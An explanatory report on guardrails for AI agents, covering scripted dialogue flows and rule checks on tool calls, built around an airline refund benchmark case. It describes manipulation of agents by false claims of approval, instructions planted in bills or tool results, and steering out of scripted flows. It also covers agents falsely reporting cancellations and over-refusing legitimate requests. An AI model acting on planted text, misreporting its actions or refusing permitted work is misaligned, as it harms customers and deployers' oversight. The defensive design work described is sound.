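# Guardrails for generative AI beyond content filtering: behavioural constraints and routing

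## What a guardrail is and what content filtering leaves out

A guardrail is a mechanism that constrains, checks or redirects a deployed AI system's behaviour while it runs. The most familiar kind is the content filter, which blocks text it classifies as unacceptable, and many people treat the two terms as synonyms. Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, in *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, use "guardrail" to mean a filter on outputs, and object that filters miss harms that involve no banned words, such as plausible but wrong financial guidance. (All three work for Luminos.AI, a vendor in this market.) In its wider sense, the term also covers mechanisms that don't check whether text is offensive, such as a program that refuses refunds above a certain sum or a step that holds an action until a person approves it.

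Such mechanisms matter most where an AI system acts as well as writes. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. The deployer, the organisation that puts the model into service, places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's messages. The system prompt often contains the deployer's policy, its written rules for what the system may do and under which conditions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing actions and receiving their results. On each pass the model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and a description of the functions available to it. It then produces either a message to the user or a tool call, a structured request to run one of those functions. Ordinary software runs the function, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Because the model has no direct access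 to, for example, a booking database, the deployer can insert a check between the model's request and its execution.

### A harmless conversation and a forbidden action

Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, shows how a commercial content filter works. Classifiers score text for hate, sexual content, self-harm and violence. The deployer sets a severity threshold for each category, and the filter annotates or blocks text at or above that threshold. Other detectors look for personal data and for attempts to override the model's instructions. Deployers can run these checks on the user's message, the final reply and, for agents, tool calls and their results.

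Suppose an airline's support agent can look up, change and cancel bookings. A customer asks it to cancel a trip from Philadelphia to New York for a refund. The agent looks up the booking and replies that the ticket is non-refundable. The customer then says that a colleague on the phone has already approved the cancellation. None of these messages contains a threat, an insult or a request for anything dangerous, so a content filter correctly passes them all. It would also pass the tool call to cancel the booking, which contains only a function name and a booking number.

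The case comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written company policy. The version on EvalScope's *τ²-bench* page, part of the manual for a testing toolkit, specifies that the customer booked between 24 and 48 hours ago and that the agent should not approve the cancellation. Under the policy that Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, drew up for the airline, the agent may cancel a wholly unused booking if at least one of these conditions holds:

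- the customer made the booking within the last 24 hours;
- the airline cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is for business class;
- the customer has travel insurance, and it covers the reason for cancelling.

A colleague's approval is not on the list. The cancellation function offers no protection either, because, according to the policy, the "API does not check that cancellation rules are met". An API is the interface through which the agent calls its functions.

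If the customer had made the same request twenty hours after booking, the agent should have granted it. The two situations differ only in the booking record and the time of the request, so a classifier given only the customer's wording cannot distinguish them, however well it is trained.

The policy also requires the agent to list the details of any change to the booking database and obtain an explicit "yes" before making it. An agent that cancelled an eligible ticket without asking would therefore break the policy. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classes about two thirds of the airline requirements as procedural requirements like this one. In the disputed case, the cancellation would be forbidden even though the customer would say yes.

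### Inside the model and outside it

A deployer can train or instruct a model to comply with rules. Both methods change what the model is likely to do, but neither makes a forbidden action impossible. In its announcement of the Agent Control Specification, an open standard for checks on agents, Microsoft explains that instructions are weak because a rule in the system prompt reaches the model in the same stream as user messages, retrieved documents, tool results and possibly an attacker's text. The airline agent receives both the 24-hour rule and the customer's story about a colleague as text to weigh, and a good model will usually weigh them correctly.

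Enforcement outside the model does not depend on that weighing. Suppose a piece of code receives every cancellation request, applies the four conditions to the booking record and forwards only the requests that qualify. The ticket then stays uncancelled even if the customer has completely persuaded the agent. This code is a rule check, which allows or denies a tool call and gives the same verdict for the same input. A verifier also runs outside the acting model. It is a second language model call that judges a proposed action against the policy before the action runs, so it can misread a conversation. Placing a check outside the agent stops the agent from skipping it but does not guarantee that the check is correct.

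External checks also have gaps. For example, they may not cover every agent in a chain. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* guide describes software in which input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer. Both could miss a cancellation made by an agent in the middle, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

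Another gap appears when the guardrail itself breaks. A guardrail that fails open lets requests through when it crashes, and one that fails closed stops them. The documentation for a guardrails library from OpenAI described failing open as the default, which it called "fail-safe mode", and offered a strict setting that raised an error instead. At the airline, failing open would let forbidden cancellations through for as long as the checking service was down. Failing closed would leave customers with valid claims waiting until it came back.

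### Where a guardrail can sit and what it can do

A guardrail can inspect the customer's message before the model runs. It can stop abuse, or mask a card number so that the model never receives it. It can do little about the disputed cancellation, because nobody has looked up the booking yet.

A guardrail can control the order of events in a dialogue. It might withhold the cancellation function until the agent has obtained a booking number and a reason, or steer the conversation back to a question the customer left unanswered.

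A guardrail placed before a tool runs can check the exact function and its arguments, as well as the booking record if the deployer gives it access. This is the airline's last chance to prevent the cancellation. A check before the reply is shown comes too late to prevent it, but can still block a false promise that a refund is on its way.

Vendors classify these positions slightly differently. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* page, which documents the company's NeMo Guardrails library, lists input, dialog, execution and output "rails" corresponding to these four places, plus retrieval rails for documents the system fetches. Microsoft distinguishes eight points, including the agent's startup and shutdown. NVIDIA describes input and output rails as the most common, although they help the airline least.

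Wherever it sits, a guardrail needs something to do with its verdict, and blocking is only one possibility.

| Outcome | What happens | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The request or action goes ahead | The booking is 20 hours old and the customer has confirmed, so the cancellation runs |
| Block | The guardrail refuses the action and the conversation continues | The agent explains that the ticket does not qualify |
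| Rewrite | The guardrail alters the text or the tool call | The model receives a message with the card number masked |
| Ask | The system waits for information or approval | The agent asks why the customer wants to cancel, or a supervisor reviews the request |
| Reroute | A router, the component that picks which model, tool or person handles a request, sends it elsewhere | A general question about baggage goes to an approved answer |
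| Hand off | The conversation passes to a person | The customer has already flown the first leg, and the policy requires a transfer |
| Stop | The whole run ends | The agent keeps repeating a forbidden call, and the software shuts the session down |

Blocking an action is different from stopping the agent. In OpenAI's agent software, a guardrail on a tool can reject a call with a message, which leaves the agent free to try something else, or it can halt the run. The airline's policy also distinguishes blocking from handing off. The agent must refuse a request that breaks the rules, and it may transfer the customer to a person only when the request falls outside what its own actions can handle.

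### False blocks and misses

Any guardrail that makes judgements can err in two ways. Its miss rate (the false-negative rate) is the share of unacceptable requests or actions it lets through. Its false block rate (the false-positive rate) is the share of acceptable ones it stops. Both rates can be low even when most of the guardrail's blocks are mistakes.

If 50 of 10,000 requests are bad, a guardrail that misses 10% of the bad ones and falsely blocks 1% of the rest will stop 45 bad requests and let 5 through. It will also block about 100 of the 9,950 acceptable requests. About 69% of the roughly 145 requests it blocks are therefore acceptable.

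In general, if *b* is the share of requests that are bad, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false block rate, the share of blocks that are right is

*b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*].

When bad requests are rare, the term with *f* dominates. In the invented case, eliminating every miss would raise the share of correct blocks only from 31% to 33%, while cutting the false block rate to 0.1% would raise it to 82%. Misses still matter, since a single missed action may do far more harm than irritating a hundred customers. But because so many blocks are wrong, it also matters what the guardrail does when it flags a request. Wrongly asking for confirmation makes the customer send one more message, while wrongly refusing may lose them a refund.

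### τ²-bench and PASS^4

Many of the available measurements of policy compliance come from the benchmark behind the airline case. Barres and colleagues built it at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, to succeed the 2024 benchmark τ-bench. It covers an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. In the airline part, the agent has the policy in its system prompt, six functions that read data and six that change it, and a mock database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. A second language model plays the customer, using a script that gives the reason for the call, what the customer knows and how to react if the agent refuses. In the telecoms part, the simulated customer also has functions, such as switching off a phone's airplane mode, and the agent must guide the customer in using them.

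The airline part contains 50 tasks, which Kang and colleagues divide into 24 that require refusal and 26 that require action. In task descriptions from a dataset on Hugging Face, one customer wants to change the number of passengers on a booking, which the policy forbids, and another wants the cheapest economy flight on the following day, which the agent has to find.

Scoring depends mainly on whether the final database matches the expected one, which it does if the agent has made exactly the changes the task calls for, or none if it calls for none. Some tasks also set conditions on the conversation, such as that the agent should not approve the disputed cancellation. In the scoring that Kang and colleagues use, a run passes only if both the database and the conversation are right, and polite phrasing does not count.

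Because a company needs an agent that follows its rules every time, researchers repeat each task. PASS^1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, and PASS^4 is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all four attempts. In *POLICYGUIDE*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested agents on airline tasks with no guardrail beyond the policy in the prompt. They measured a PASS^4 of 46% for OpenAI's GPT 5.4, 72% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 48% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT 5.4 had a PASS^1 of 64%. If its chance of success had been 64% on every attempt at every task, its PASS^4 would have been about 17%. The actual 46% is much higher, which means that the agent handles some tasks reliably and fails repeatedly on others.

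The overall score can mislead unless refusal and action results are also reported separately. GPT 5.4 passed 18 of the 24 refusal tasks in all four attempts but only 5 of the 26 action tasks. An agent that refused every request would be useless to an airline, but in principle it would pass all 24 refusal tasks and none of the action tasks, for a PASS^4 of 48%, slightly higher than GPT 5.4's.

Newer models do better on single attempts. Sierra reports that frontier models now routinely exceed 80% PASS^1 in all three of these domains. But the test has faults. Barres and colleagues had annotators review 100 airline conversations. The simulated customer made errors in 47 of them, and in 13 of those the error made the task impossible to complete. PASS^4 is especially sensitive to these errors because one spoiled attempt in four fails the whole task. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original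 τ-bench warns of known problems in the grading or wording of nearly half its airline tasks. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* announcement introduced the next version in March 2026 with corrections from outside audits, so scores from different versions are not strictly comparable.

The mix of tasks also limits what the scores can predict. Nearly half of the airline tasks call for refusal, compared with one request in 200 at the imaginary company above. With the same miss rate of 10% and false block rate of 1%, almost 99% of a guardrail's blocks would be correct on a benchmark with the airline mix, compared with 31% at the company.

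## Constraining a conversation with instructions and scripted flows

The simplest way to constrain an AI system is to put a rule in its system prompt. The airline could write that the agent may cancel a booking only if one of the four conditions holds. This takes minutes and needs no extra software. It also covers situations that nobody anticipated, since the model can apply the rule to whatever the customer says. But nothing outside the model enforces the rule, so the model may break it if a customer asks for something else.

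*Control Illusion* (2025) tested how six models handled such competing requests. The models followed a single constraint 74.8% to 90.8% of the time when nothing contradicted it. When the system prompt and the user's message conflicted, none of three ways of separating them, including one with added emphasis, consistently gave the system prompt priority. *IHEval* (2025) found no noticeable improvement from telling the model outright that the system message outranks everything else.

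Company policies are also long, which makes matters worse. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a review of research on system prompts, cites several papers arguing that explicit priorities help keep behaviour consistent. It also cites studies in which instructions became unstable over many turns, or outputs became less stable when developers added or reordered guidelines. According to *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), just adding a list of banned words made hand-written test cases significantly harder. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, followed system prompts much better than the older GPT-4o, but it improved less on tests where instructions conflicted.

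Most of these measurements used models from 2024 and early 2025, and later models follow instructions better. But the newer agents in the airline test, which had the policy only in their system prompt, still failed many tasks at least once in four attempts.

### Flows in NeMo Guardrails

Before language models, developers of customer-service bots usually wrote out the conversation in advance. Software sorted each message into one of a fixed set of intents, such as "cancel booking", then chose a prepared reply based on the current state of the dialogue. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) point out in *NeMo Guardrails* that this gives tight control but makes the bots rigid and laborious to update. Their open-source toolkit, built at NVIDIA, keeps the scripts but uses a language model to interpret the customer's messages and word the replies.

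The developer writes the scripts, or flows, in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python-like syntax. Under the rules in NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax*, a flow for the airline's cancellations might look like this:

```text
define user request cancellation
  "I want to cancel my trip"
  "Please cancel my flight and refund me"
  "Can I get my money back for this booking?"
```

define flow cancel booking
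  user request cancellation
  bot ask for booking number and reason
  user give booking number and reason
  $qualifies = execute check_cancellation_rules
  if $qualifies
    bot list details and ask for confirmation
    when user confirm cancellation
      execute cancel_booking
      bot report cancellation
    else when user decline cancellation
      bot confirm booking unchanged
  else
    bot explain booking does not qualify
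```

The first block gives sample messages for one canonical form, a short standard description of what a message means. A working version would need similar blocks for the other customer messages. The developer separately supplies the two Python functions named after "execute". One applies the four conditions to the booking record, and the other cancels the booking.

A customer might write, "My plans fell through, can I have a refund for Friday?" The toolkit finds the most similar sample messages, shows them to the model with their canonical forms, and asks it to write a canonical form for the new message. The examples steer the model towards the forms on the developer's list, but unlike an old-style intent, the answer can be one that isn't on the list. Here the model should produce "request cancellation".

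That form matches the first line of the flow, so the runtime, the program that interprets Colang, follows the flow's next step and asks for the booking number and the reason. The model does not choose this step. It only words the question, unless the developer has supplied fixed text. After the customer replies, the flow runs the eligibility check. It cancels the booking only if the booking passes and the customer has given the explicit "yes" that the airline's policy requires.

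The model can still make errors when it interprets the customer's message and when it writes the reply. It might read "yes, I see" as a confirmation. If instructed to explain that a booking does not qualify, it might hint at an exception. Fixed text would prevent the hint, but it would not address the customer's particular circumstances.

### When no flow matches

In the disputed case, the flow rejects the cancellation and the customer replies that a colleague on the phone has already approved it. The model might label this message "claim earlier approval", a form that no flow contains. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, the toolkit then retrieves the most similar examples from the existing flows and prompts the model to generate the next step itself.

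Rebedea and colleagues present this as a strength. If a developer has written a flow for booking bus tickets, the model should be able to improvise a similar one for flights. This freedom is also a risk for the airline, because instead of repeating the refusal, the model may choose "report cancellation", a step it has seen in an example, and tell the customer that the trip is cancelled when it is not.

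The developer can close this gap by adding a canonical form for claims of approval and a flow that repeats the refusal. But the next customer may cite a bereavement or a strike, and the response to any message the script does not cover is again left to the model. Rebedea and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is imperfect. They advise developers to avoid using the toolkit alone where possible, especially for safety, and to combine it with the protections trained into the model.

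### The 2023 evaluation

The original evaluation tested whether models could match a customer's message to the right part of the script. Rebedea and colleagues turned the 77 intents in a public collection of messages to a bank into canonical forms and wrote a simple flow for each. They then tested the models on 231 messages, three per intent.

OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the right canonical form for 77% of the messages and the right next step for 83%. The second figure can be higher because the model may choose the right step even when it words the canonical form slightly wrong. On a similar collection of small talk, where the researchers could also score the final reply, accuracy was 89% for the canonical form, 90% for the next step and 91% for the reply. They concluded that each of the three stages improves performance, but each gain on small talk amounts to only two or three messages.

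The number of stored examples mattered more. Text-davinci-003 recognised 50% of the banking messages with one example per canonical form, 65% with three, and 77% with all the available examples. Rebedea and colleagues recommend at least three, and these figures suggest that more would help. GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to phrase the forms in its own way, so it produced the exact canonical form only 38% of the time. Its score rose to 73% when the toolkit instead matched its output to the most similar form the developer had defined.

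These scores are for single messages, but the cancellation flow needs the model to read three correctly. With similarity matching, text-davinci-003 scored 82%. If it read each message correctly at that rate and its errors were independent, it would read all three correctly in about 55% of conversations. A model should do better for an airline with a dozen canonical forms than for a bank with 77, and current models should do better than those of 2023. But NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* still gives dialogue results only from 2023 and March 2024. Google's text-bison has the best of these results on the banking messages, with 92% for the canonical form and 94% for the next step.

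The evaluation also lacks a comparison with a model that has the same rules in its system prompt. Although it shows that models could find their place in a script, it therefore does not show that the script made them comply more often.

### What the toolkit has become

The toolkit now has five kinds of rail, and scripted flows belong to one of them, the dialog rails. While a flow runs, retrieval rails can discard a passage from a document before it reaches the model, and execution rails check the inputs and outputs of the developer's own functions.

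The toolkit has also become cheaper to run. In 2023 it made three model calls in sequence for each reply, so a reply took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as one without the toolkit. Developers can now have the model predict the canonical form, the next step and the reply in a single call. For text-davinci-003, this lowered accuracy on the banking messages by only two percentage points.

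NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines. LLMRails runs everything, including Colang flows. IORails is faster and checks inputs, outputs and tool calls, but cannot run dialogue flows. The recommended set-up selects IORails whenever the configuration allows it, unless the developer specifies otherwise. Most of the examples in Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, which covers the version included in its OpenShift AI platform, are also checks on messages, such as detecting an email address or a password. Scripted dialogue flows, which set the toolkit apart in 2023, now seem to be a specialist feature.

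Its use with agents has grown. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list support for tool calling as new in version 0.17. Red Hat's version can apply rails at a gateway between agents and their tools, so that a deployer defines the rails once for many tools. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* says that IORails checks that each tool call names a tool the developer has declared and that its arguments fit the tool's schema, a formal description of what the tool accepts. If a model calls an undeclared tool such as "delete_database", IORails blocks the call. The checks need no further model call, and they fail closed, meaning that IORails also blocks a tool call if it can't complete the checks.

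The tool checks do not enforce company policy, however. A request to cancel a non-refundable ticket passes if the booking number has the right format. If the developer mistypes the name of a tool check in the configuration, the library falls back to LLMRails and the IORails checks do not run. The library only logs a warning when this happens, but a stricter setting makes it raise an error instead.

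NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether LLMRails can validate tool calls. *Engine Feature Support* lists the feature for both engines, while *Tool Calling* restricts it to IORails and calls it experimental. A deployer who wants both the cancellation flow and these checks should therefore test the checks with an invalid call before relying on them.

### Giving the agent one step at a time

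A script can also control which instructions and tools the agent has at each step. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compares this design with a single long prompt. The researchers tested both on their own benchmark, JourneyBench, which consists of 703 simulated conversations about online shopping, loan applications and telecoms. They work at Observe.AI, which uses the step-by-step design to handle more than 6,000 calls a day in its clients' contact centres.

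Each of the three domains has a procedure structured as a graph. Each node is a task, such as assessing the risk of a loan, with its own instructions, tools and conditions for moving on. The procedure continues to one node if the risk tool returns "acceptable" and to another if it returns "high".

The first design, the Static-Prompt Agent, receives the whole procedure as one system prompt, with the branches written as if-then sentences and every tool available from the start. The second, the Dynamic-Prompt Agent, receives only the instructions and tools for its current node. After each tool call, ordinary code evaluates the conditions, chooses the next node and replaces the prompt and the tools. An agent that is still verifying a customer's identity cannot approve the loan, because it has no tool for doing so.

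Balaji and colleagues score the agents with what they call the User Journey Coverage Score. A conversation scores zero unless the agent makes exactly the expected tool calls in the expected order. If it does, the conversation's score is

Σ*Cᵢ* / Σ*Eᵢ*,

where *Eᵢ* is the number of arguments expected in the *i*-th call and *Cᵢ* is the number that the agent got right. The User Journey Coverage Score is the average over all conversations.

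For example, agents of both designs sometimes used a credit score of 700, copied from a tool's description, when the customer had said 720. If the expected calls had five arguments in total, that mistake would reduce the conversation's score to 0.8. Skipping the risk assessment or making one harmless extra lookup would reduce it to zero. This makes the measure stricter about method than τ²-bench, which mainly compares final databases.

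The conversations come in three versions: one where everything works, one where a tool returns an error, and one where the customer lacks a required piece of information. In the last two, the agent should make no calls that depend on the missing result. The table gives the long-prompt score followed by the step-by-step score.

| Model | Average of three domains | Everything works | A tool fails | Information is missing |
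|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 → 0.717 | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 → 0.649 | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 → 0.578 | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 → 0.330 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 |

Every model scored higher on average with the step-by-step design, and each gained most in telecoms. Balaji and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4o-mini with this design beat the larger GPT-4o with the long prompt on average (0.649 to 0.564). But when everything worked, GPT-4o with the long prompt scored much higher (0.871 to 0.718).

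For the two GPT models, all of the gain from the step-by-step design came from conversations in which something went wrong. An agent with the long prompt often carried on after a failed identity check because it could still use the later tools. The step-by-step agent did not have those tools, so it stopped.

Two features of the test favour the step-by-step design. First, the graph that steers the agent also defines the right answer, so the agent starts with a perfect encoding of the procedure. A real company has to translate a written policy into code and may get it wrong. Second, the simulated customers follow a planned path through the graph, apart from occasional errors such as inventing a payment method or leaving early. Balaji and colleagues tested only a small selection of models, which they attribute to the $388.88 cost of testing. Those models date from 2024, and a current frontier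 model might handle the long prompt well enough to narrow the gap.

### The price of a script

A scripted flow can keep a customer from getting useful information, as in one of the telecoms conversations in *Beyond IVR*. A server error has prevented the agent from verifying the customer, who asks in the meantime whether there is an outage downtown. The long-prompt agent checks and reports one, while the step-by-step agent replies that it has no tool for this. JourneyBench counts the refusal as correct because the procedure graph puts verification first. The customer might reasonably disagree, since an outage affecting a whole district is not really private information. If this is bad service, the fault is in the graph, and JourneyBench cannot detect it because it judges agents by whether they follow the graph.

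Customers also change course. Someone cancelling a flight may ask halfway through whether moving it would be cheaper, and then return to the cancellation. Balaji and colleagues state that their design supports corrections mid-flow, but the graphs run in only one direction, so an agent cannot go back to a node it has completed. Even in the short airline flow above, a customer who gives the booking number and the reason in the first message has to give them again.

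*ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security Dialogue Rails* (2025), slides from a computational linguistics conference, labels the two sides of the trade-off "Prison of Structure" and "Predictable and Efficient". It describes a compromise in Rasa CALM, another toolkit for building assistants. A model reads the whole conversation and translates it into commands, such as starting a particular flow, and ordinary code then runs the flow. A separate component handles interruptions, side questions and vague requests. For example, if it is unclear what a customer wants done with a bank card, the assistant asks whether to freeze, unfreeze or cancel it.

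*POLICYGUIDE*, by Kang and colleagues, makes the script even more flexible. A second model tracks each of the customer's requests separately on a graph of the policy and gives the agent its next instruction. A question about changing a flight can stay open while a cancellation is unfinished. Code stores the position of each request, but the model assesses whether the conditions for moving on are met, so this flexibility brings back the possibility that a model misinterprets the conversation.

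Detecting a change of subject is difficult. The tutorial's example is a customer who wants to visit Miami, asks about flying there and then asks how to get a pilot's licence. Each step follows naturally from the one before, but the last has nothing to do with booking a trip. According to the slides, even people find it hard to say where such a conversation goes off topic.

Scripted flows also need upkeep. When the airline changes its refund rules, someone has to find and revise every flow that mentions refunds, often adding new sample messages. Language models can help with the drafting. Balaji and colleagues generated ten candidate procedures in under an hour, and estimate that experts would have taken weeks to write comparable ones by hand. But the five contact-centre workers who reviewed the drafts unanimously approved only four. The researchers also concede that their design depends on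 modelling the business's rules precisely, which is hard where procedures change often or are poorly documented.

Those who favour scripts can answer that a deployer need not script everything. NeMo Guardrails leaves the model to handle whatever the flows do not cover, and the tutorial likewise recommends combining the strengths of language models with the reliability of older systems. The airline could write flows only for requests that lead to one of the six functions that change the database, and let the model freely answer questions about baggage or flight times. It would then have few scripts to maintain, and customers would face rigid conversations only where a mistake has serious consequences.

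This works only if the agent cannot call the same functions outside the scripted flow. If it can call the cancellation function at any time, a customer can avoid the eligibility check by steering the conversation out of the flow. The airline can either withhold the function outside the flow, as the step-by-step design does, or attach the check to the function itself, as OpenAI advises.

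## Checking tool calls against written rules

A rule check runs after an agent makes a tool call and before the software executes it. The check reads the function's name, its arguments and any records the deployer has connected to it, such as a booking database. If it denies the call, the database stays unchanged and the agent receives an error message instead of a result.

The airline's cancellation rule fits in a few lines:

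```text
allow cancel(booking) if
      the signed-in customer owns the booking
  and nobody has flown any part of it
  and (    the customer made it within the last 24 hours
        or the airline cancelled the flight
        or the ticket is for business class
        or the customer has insurance that covers the reason )
  and the customer has confirmed this cancellation
otherwise deny
```

Suppose the customer who wants to cancel the trip from Philadelphia to New York bought an economy ticket without insurance 30 hours ago, and the flight is still running. The customer owns the booking and has not flown, so the first two conditions hold. All four alternatives in the brackets are false, so the check denies the call. The story about a colleague on the phone doesn't affect the result because the rule has no condition about it.

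### Which facts the check can trust

The airline might let supervisors approve exceptions by adding "or a supervisor has approved it" to the alternatives. The check should then look for an approval that a supervisor, signed in to a staff account, has recorded for that booking. If it relied instead on an "approved" argument that the agent filled in when calling the cancellation function, a customer who persuaded the agent would also get past the check.

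Rule checks should also treat the agent's own statements with caution. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns written policies into rule checks, which take facts only from tool results and the customer's messages. The rule checker in *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) reads the database directly and also ignores free text inside tool results, where an attacker could plant a sentence claiming that the customer has already agreed.

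A customer's word is good evidence that the customer consented, but not of what a supervisor did. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one action, its exact arguments and the state of the database at that moment, and accepts it only once. A "yes" to cancelling one booking therefore cannot authorise cancelling another. LeanGuard also records each call before running it, so if the booking system fails to reply, the agent cannot try again and risk a second refund.

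Strict rules about evidence can block honest requests. Yu and colleagues tested such rules on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. The rules allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or had dealt with before. Attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time without the rules and never with them. But success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%, though with only 16 tasks this difference could be due to chance. In one task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The rules blocked the payment because they could not distinguish a genuine bill from a planted one.

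### Trigger rules and generated code

A developer can write these checks in an ordinary programming language, but a small dedicated language makes them easier to review. In the language of Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the action to enforce. The airline's rule could look like this, where the exclamation mark means "not":

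```text
rule @check_cancellation
trigger cancel_reservation
check
    !meets_cancellation_rules
enforce
    stop
end
```

A rule can stop the action, run a different one, have a language model reconsider, or ask the user. Wang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that asks its user before sending money to anyone outside the family. Asking the user suits a personal assistant, whose user would bear the loss, but it would be useless at the airline, because the customer would approve the forbidden cancellation.

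In Wang and colleagues' tests, hand-written rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots, while adding only milliseconds of delay. But a rule applies only to the events it specifies, so an agent can freely use any tool that no rule covers.

Most of the work in implementing the short rule above is writing the function "meets_cancellation_rules". *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes ToolGuard, a system that uses language models to write such functions. A model first reads the policy and lists the requirements that apply to each tool, with the policy sentences that support them. It also invents examples, such as a permitted cancellation 18 hours after booking and a forbidden one after 36 hours without insurance. The system turns these examples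 into software tests, and a model writes and rewrites the guard code until the code passes or the attempts run out. A person can review both the list and the code. When the agent later calls the tool, the guard receives the arguments, the conversation and access to functions that only read data.

Both stages introduce errors. GPT-4o, the best-scoring model for the first stage, found 77% of the relevant policy passages in the airline test. GPT-4.1 then wrote guards that passed an average of 75% of the hand-written tests for each function, or 82% when people had prepared the list of requirements. For one function, the pass rate was 54%.

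The guards still helped when Zwerdling and colleagues tried them on 22 airline tasks from the original τ-bench in which the customer asks for something forbidden. The agent's success rate on a single attempt rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks where it succeeded on all ten attempts rose from 22.7% to 50.0%. These tasks can't measure how often the guards block acceptable requests. In the software tests, the guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, partly because faulty code stopped before returning a decision. Developers can already try the method with the ToolGuard component for Langflow's agent-building software, described in Langflow's *Policies (Beta)*.

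### Rules about order and history

A check that looks at each tool call separately can approve a series of calls that together break a rule. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) gives this problem its name and lists four forms, including the cumulative sum violation. For example, if an agent may refund a total of $200 without approval, three refunds of $150 each pass the check even though they total $450. To catch this, the check has to take earlier calls into account.

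Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C for rules of this kind. It keeps a trace, which is a list of the agent's calls with their arguments, their results and relevant facts from the database. Its main operators are these:

| Operator | Meaning | Possible airline rule |
|---|---|---|
| Forall | Every call to a tool meets a condition | No voucher exceeds $200 |
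| Exists | At least one call meets a condition | The agent looks up the customer's profile at some point |
| Before | A call needs a particular earlier call | The agent reads a booking before cancelling it |
| After | A call creates a duty to make a later one | The agent sends a receipt after each cancellation |

The Before rule in the table has a precise form. For any booking *b*,

∀*t* [cancel(*b*) at *t* → ∃*t′* < *t* such that read(*b*) at *t′*].

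If the agent cancels a booking at time *t*, it must have read that booking at an earlier time *t′*. The After rule has the same structure, but with *t′* > *t*. A fifth operator, Seq, requires two calls to occur in a given order.

If the airline combines the Before and After rules with the need for confirmation, each booking passes through a small set of states:

| State of the booking | Can the agent cancel it? | Can the session end properly? | What leads to the next state |
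|---|---|---|---|
| Not read | No | Yes | The agent reads the booking |
| Read | No | Yes | The customer confirms |
| Confirmed | Yes, if the booking qualifies | Yes | The cancellation runs |
| Receipt due | Already cancelled | No | The agent sends the receipt |
| Receipt sent | Already cancelled | Yes | – |

The customer in the disputed case can easily reach the third state. The condition "if the booking qualifies" then prevents the cancellation, so the airline needs to check its records as well as the order of events, and Agent-C can check both.

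Agent-C translates the rules and the trace into logic instead of storing a table like this one. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy formulas, to check whether the session could still continue in a way that obeys every rule. If the agent tries to cancel a booking it has not read, Agent-C rejects the call because no later action can satisfy the rule that the booking be read first. If only the receipt is missing, Agent-C allows the cancellation because the agent can still send the receipt later. If the agent tries to end the session without sending the receipt, the solver finds no way to comply. Agent-C then marks the session as ending in error but does not send the receipt itself.

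After rejecting a call, Agent-C has the model generate another. If the model runs on the developer's own machines, Agent-C can discard just the faulty part of the output. Commercial providers do not give it enough access to do that, so it has to prompt the model again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the original τ-bench. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the airline agent, the share of runs that obeyed the encoded rules rose from 70% to 100%. The share that both obeyed the rules and completed the task barely changed, from 42.0% to 43.5%. With GPT-5, this share rose from 38.0% to 42.8%. The design should produce perfect obedience, so the small gains in completed tasks are more informative, because an agent still has to find the right call after a bad one is rejected.

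The benefit was greater when the simulated customer was trying to cause harm. In 17 such retail tasks, the unguarded Claude agent completed the harmful action in 29% of runs, and the guarded agent never did. However, Agent-C increased the average time for ordinary tasks from 333 to 480 seconds with the open model Qwen3-32B.

### Policies in a proof language

A rule checker is a program, so it may contain mistakes. Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. They defined precisely what each rule means, then proved that, for every possible history, the checker allows a call only if the call satisfies that definition.

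A LeanGuard policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. The checker allows a call exactly when

(at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no error occurs).

Because every call needs a permit, the checker denies calls to any tool that the policy does not mention. AgentSpec allows such calls by default. The last condition makes LeanGuard fail closed. Suppose a rule denies cancellations of bookings more than 24 hours old, and one booking has no date. A carelessly written program might let the call through because it could not establish that the booking is too old. LeanGuard treats the missing date as an error and denies the call.

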